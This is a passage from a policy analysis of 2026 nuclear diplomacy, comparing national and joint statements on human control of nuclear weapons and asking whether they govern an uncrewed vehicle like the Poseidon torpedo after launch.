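Other diplomacy in 2026 produced little that would bind a nuclear-armed state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without agreement. In October the UN disarmament committee passed Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, which concerns disarmament in general, by 150 votes to 7, with China and Russia opposed and the United States and France abstaining, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). By early December, 75 states at the first review conference of the Treaty on the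 Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had called for nuclear weapons to remain entirely under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat (2026) reports.

### After a person has ordered the launch

None of these texts clearly governs what an uncrewed vehicle does once a person has ordered its launch:

| Text | What people must control | Does it cover a vehicle already on its way? |
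|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Probably not, because it would then forbid ballistic missiles |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No, if that decision came before launch |
| China, 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Possibly, but "relevant" has no definition |
| General Assembly, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | The link to the vehicle, but probably not its navigation |
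| India, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No, if that decision came before launch |

China's wording could reach furthest, because its 2021 position paper also called for efforts to ensure that people could suspend relevant weapons "at any time". If that applied to nuclear weapons, there would have to be a way to recall Poseidon or make it harmless during its journey. But China almost certainly doesn't count its own hundreds of ballistic missiles as "relevant", since nobody can suspend them after launch either, and it would have little reason to treat a nuclear torpedo differently.

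If the vehicle instead waits for orders after launch, launching it only deploys it, and the decision to use the weapon comes later. Under the Biden–Xi wording, a person would have to make that later decision too. A torpedo would comply if it lay in the ocean until an officer sent an attack signal on the president's orders, but not if it attacked by itself after losing contact. Russian experts describe a torpedo that can wait like this, but Russia was not a party to the Biden–Xi statement.
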